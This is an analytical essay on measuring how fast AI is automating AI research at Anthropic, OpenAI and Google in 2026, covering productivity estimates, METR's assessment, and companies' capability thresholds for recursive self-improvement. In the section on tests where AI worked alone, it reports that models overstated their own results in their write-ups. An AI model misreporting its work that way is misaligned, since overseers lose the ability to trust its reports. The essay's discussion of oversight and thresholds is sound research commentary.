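In March 2026, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development with people supervising only at a high level. Chan and colleagues report that the share had risen to 26% by August. According to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), the 26% is work that Anthropic's model Claude can mostly do "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", although people still supervise it. If Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with the rest.

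Two data points aren't enough to determine what curve the share is following. It would reach 90% in September 2027 if it kept rising by five percentage points a month, or in early 2027 if it followed an S-curve, with the odds that AI leads a piece of work growing as fast as before. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. If Anthropic has been automating the easiest work first, the remaining work is probably harder to automate, which would make all these dates too early.

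Anthropic reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and that contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued in July 2026 that, under standard economic assumptions, this meant coding agents alone had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. He noted that others at METR disagreed.

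How much the extra code speeds up research depends on whether it is useful. If researchers used to spend half their time on other work, and each piece of code required a fixed amount of that work, even instant coding could only have doubled their output. An eightfold rise therefore means either that they can replace some of the other work with code, such as by trying more ideas instead of thinking longer about each, or that much of the code achieves little.

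OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents' running time for every human workday. Agents therefore accounted for about 76% of all hours worked, but an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

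OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, when OpenAI began counting, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

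Google has said that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas, to varying degrees depending on the task, but it gave no figure that could be compared with next year's. The companies also can't be ranked against each other, because Anthropic sorts work by how much supervision it needed while OpenAI counts hours. Tadepalli notes that there is no agreed measure of the automation of AI research, and that the published statistics may not be the ones that matter most for forecasting an intelligence explosion.

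### Time horizons and pretraining loss

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that it grew more than a thousandfold, from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. The same model's horizon at 80% success was only 3.1 hours.

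If the horizon kept doubling every 131 days, as it has recently, six more doublings would take just over two years and raise it from 16 hours to about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work. Chan and colleagues extrapolate similarly and expect AI to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

The time horizon measures ability on tasks with clear scoring, so it may overstate how useful a model is at work. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automated tests.

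Pretraining loss measures a more basic ability, predicting text. Companies train a language model to do this before they train it to follow instructions and solve problems. Loss is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity expresses the same thing as a number of choices. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones.

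In November 2026, OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits one straight line to the figures up to February 2026 and another to those after it. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year along the first line and by 0.156 a year along the second, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

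A sevenfold change in slope doesn't mean that research became seven times as fast. The LessWrong user gw points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After that, OpenAI could quickly use the computing power it had built up. On a chart of finished models, this looks like a sudden burst of progress even if the researchers had worked at a steady pace. The explanation is plausible for the first jump, and OpenAI's next few models will test it, because a backlog eventually runs out.

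General indexes of capability did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, published on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of reasoning before an answer. If a new model gained less from long reasoning than an old one, it could predict text much better but score only a little higher on benchmarks.

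In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), answered OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company's AI could become much better at research with no change in loss.

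### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders need data on unreleased models to measure the speed of progress at the frontier. METR got unusual access to such data between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal benchmark results, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

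METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

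METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 of the old pace, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would therefore make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

Growth in computing is another possible cause of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Readers can't fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep information from competitors.

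Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time companies began training models to reason at length. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests an explanation that doesn't involve AI speeding up AI research. According to nostalgebraist, this was really an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar factor only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later. Each company's rate of improvement would then have roughly doubled once, from the same cause. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the acceleration at OpenAI.

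This explanation fits the public data well, and METR itself thinks that causes other than AI contributed to the change in late 2025. But METR's 80% refers to the acceleration in autumn 2026, and its reasons for that judgement are redacted. More data could help decide between the two explanations. A new training method raises the pace once, while a feedback loop should keep raising it, so a pace that stayed at 1.9 through 2027 would support nostalgebraist's explanation.

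Benchmarks may also have exaggerated the 2024 acceleration. Epoch AI looked for it in four measures and found no sign of it in one, a set of unusual programming problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Companies had not been training their models specifically for problems like these.

### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment or see its unredacted version.

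Cotra's calculation works through the 90% example in reverse. Since growth in training compute did not speed up, software must have improved more than twice as fast to double the total, and she uses a range of two to three times. She then assumes that labour and chips for experiments matter equally, so researchers must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from the company's internal models.

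Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to everyone at Anthropic living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and stresses that having ten times as many researchers would be different because they would get in one another's way. This distinction matters for Chan and colleagues' estimate of how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day, and models use about 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of human research, so OpenAI could generate enough for 20 million researcher-days of work every day. Even if AI became as good as an expert, 20 million researchers working in parallel would achieve far less than a few thousand working thousands of times as fast.

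How much overall progress speeds up when researchers work faster is very uncertain. In April 2026, Anthropic said that doubling overall progress would require roughly ten times the speed-up it was then observing. Its staff had reported being four times as productive, so the required speed-up would be about 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* was very sceptical of this and guessed that a speed-up of about five times would be enough. If the staff's latest figure of twelve is accurate, a doubling of progress is roughly what Cotra's method predicts and much more than Anthropic's did. But employees may be poor judges of their own speed, so the agreement with Cotra's method could be a coincidence.

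### Tests in which AI worked alone

AI has done much worse when it had to produce a research result by itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of inventiveness.

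Kirgis and colleagues tested a wider range of skills in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026. They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. Two questions are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but they show that an agent can finish the engineering without producing research that experts accept.

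These findings are compatible with METR's. At Anthropic and OpenAI, people choose the questions, notice when an agent has gone wrong and decide which results to trust. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues removed most of that help. AI could double a company's pace of progress by speeding up hundreds of experiments, even if it couldn't think of the one worth running. In the example of the 100 tasks, having good ideas may be among the last ten.

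The tests count against the view that AI can already take over the whole research process, but they have limits. The models Epoch AI tested had about as much to spend on their experiments as a heavy user at OpenAI can spend on AI in a day, and companies can use stronger models that they have not released. AI has also succeeded at some open-ended research. Chan and colleagues cite systems that beat human experts on a problem in AI safety, and an automated pipeline whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Failures on one or two questions and successes on a few others can't show how often AI succeeds at research in general.

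### Experiments on the feedback loop

Faster research does not establish that AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the report's findings at Anthropic strong evidence that AI will soon automate all AI research, and moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. The second conclusion depends on whether the feedback from better AI to faster research is strong enough to accelerate progress with a fixed stock of chips.

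Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point on Epoch AI's index makes research about 15% more productive. At that rate, the twelvefold speed-up that staff report would take a gain of about 18 points. Claude Opus 4.8 was already 16 points above the model they used as a baseline, and Anthropic's newest internal models probably score higher. The loop may therefore be close to the threshold, but this rough check also depends on how well employees judge their own speed.

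Historical data are a poor guide because companies added chips and researchers at the same time, so Ho and Whitfill called for experiments that change one input while holding the others fixed. For instance, a company could randomly give some research teams a tenth of their usual computing power for three months and measure how much their progress slowed. If it slowed by nearly nine-tenths, extra AI researchers would help little without extra chips.

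Another experiment would test whether experiments must grow with the largest models to stay useful. Researchers could take improvements that AI had found on small models and try them on models ten, a hundred and a thousand times as large. If most still worked, a company could keep making progress with a fixed stock of chips. The largest trials would be expensive, and a company would have little commercial reason to run them on improvements that had failed on smaller models.

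A more direct test of the loop would compare how much successive AI systems improve the same model. Epoch AI's October test comes close to this. Repeating it with methods that newer models had never seen would show whether AI is getting better at improving AI.

Companies could also settle many open questions by publishing data they already have. Chan and colleagues want to know how each company divides its research spending among staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI systems that do research. Data on how researchers' use of their time is changing would also help, since a task that takes up a growing share of their day is probably one that AI can't yet do.

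### From measurements to thresholds

The largest developers have promised stronger safeguards if AI reaches certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds, and some of these thresholds concern AI research. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework. The table gives Anthropic's AI research threshold from July 2026, as Cotra describes it, and those from the 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks.

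| Company | Threshold for faster research | Threshold for fuller automation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Not part of this threshold |
| OpenAI | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
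| Google DeepMind | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind base their thresholds for faster research on the speed of progress, while OpenAI bases its threshold on how much help researchers get. OpenAI could therefore reach its threshold much earlier, since a researcher can have an excellent assistant long before the company's models improve twice as fast.

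Reaching the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's higher threshold would require a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. If software and training compute contribute equally to progress, software has to improve nine times as fast for overall progress to be five times as fast. If labour and chips for experiments also contribute equally to software progress, researchers would have to work 81 times as fast. Under the same assumptions, they would have to work nine times as fast to reach Anthropic's threshold of a doubling.

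Anthropic appears to be closest to a threshold. According to Cotra, it told investors in a November 2026 securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in the table, and she reads METR's assessment as showing that it already has. OpenAI's report on research acceleration describes progress towards an automated researcher but does not compare it with the framework's thresholds. It is unclear whether an AI intern that can complete well-defined tasks lasting a few days is worth as much as a mid-career engineer. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Google's statement about how widely its staff use AI is too general to test against either of its thresholds.

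### Thresholds and indicators from outside the companies

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, Krystal Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The question about configurations could lead to a threshold based on what AI may change without approval, rather than on the speed of progress. If two companies have both doubled their speed, but one requires a person to approve every change to its training process while the other lets AI make changes overnight, a threshold based on speed would not distinguish between them.

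Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to officials and independent auditors. These include the fraction of research contributions that AI produces, the pace of efficiency gains, where companies rely on AI for high-stakes research decisions, and incidents involving internal systems. Chan and colleagues also suggest placing auditors inside the companies and limiting how fast capabilities grow. They admit it is hard to define an intelligence explosion precisely enough to detect one, and leave that to future work.

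Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Chan's co-authors, has proposed "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss. Each company would promise not to train past a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Loss is useful for this because a company can often forecast it before an expensive training run, and so knows in advance whether the run would cross a limit. Kaplan welcomes the idea but lists three drawbacks of loss that a complete system would have to make up for. Such a system would certainly need another measure for gains from reinforcement learning. Companies would also have to agree on a common text sample, because a loss measured on OpenAI's code can't be compared with one measured on other text.

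### Thresholds that are vague or that companies cross unnoticed

The phrase "substantially faster" in Google DeepMind's framework could mean 1.3 times or 3 times. Anthropic's threshold has a number, but people can still disagree about whether the company has crossed it. The threshold refers to overall progress, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. It also depends on whether AI is plausibly the cause, and METR's best guess is that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic counted only AI's contribution, then at that share overall progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace before AI alone had doubled it.

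A company also has to decide how sure it must be that it has crossed a threshold. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2, so Anthropic would already have crossed it under a cautious rule that applies once the interval reaches 2. If the rule required the whole interval to lie above 2, the company could progress at twice the old pace for a long time before it had to act. A company that chooses between these rules after seeing the figures can pick the one that gives the result it prefers.

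In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before automating all of it. The threshold Anthropic adopted in July covers that case.

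Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought a speed-up above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

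METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that by 15 July, Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. An early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger is high, so that the company has time to prepare, and recognizing the crossing late left less of that time.

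The public had even less warning because the company had not yet released its most capable models. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated its speed-up at at least 1.5 times in one document published with a new model and about 1.7 times in another, and that including recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9 times. From the released models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump with Mythos and no lasting acceleration.

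Any threshold that requires evidence of a lasting trend involves some delay. OpenAI's higher threshold can be met if progress stays five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. If the company waited three months to be sure, it would by then have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. The alternative test, whether AI is a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning, but METR wrote in the title of a November 2026 update that research abilities "are getting harder to measure".

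A company may also act in time without slowing its research much. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training OpenAI analysed, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the fall. A threshold that applies to one model can therefore leave the pace of a company's research nearly unchanged. A limit on all the company's research computing would avoid this, but without exceptions it would also slow the safety work the company needed to do before lifting the limit.
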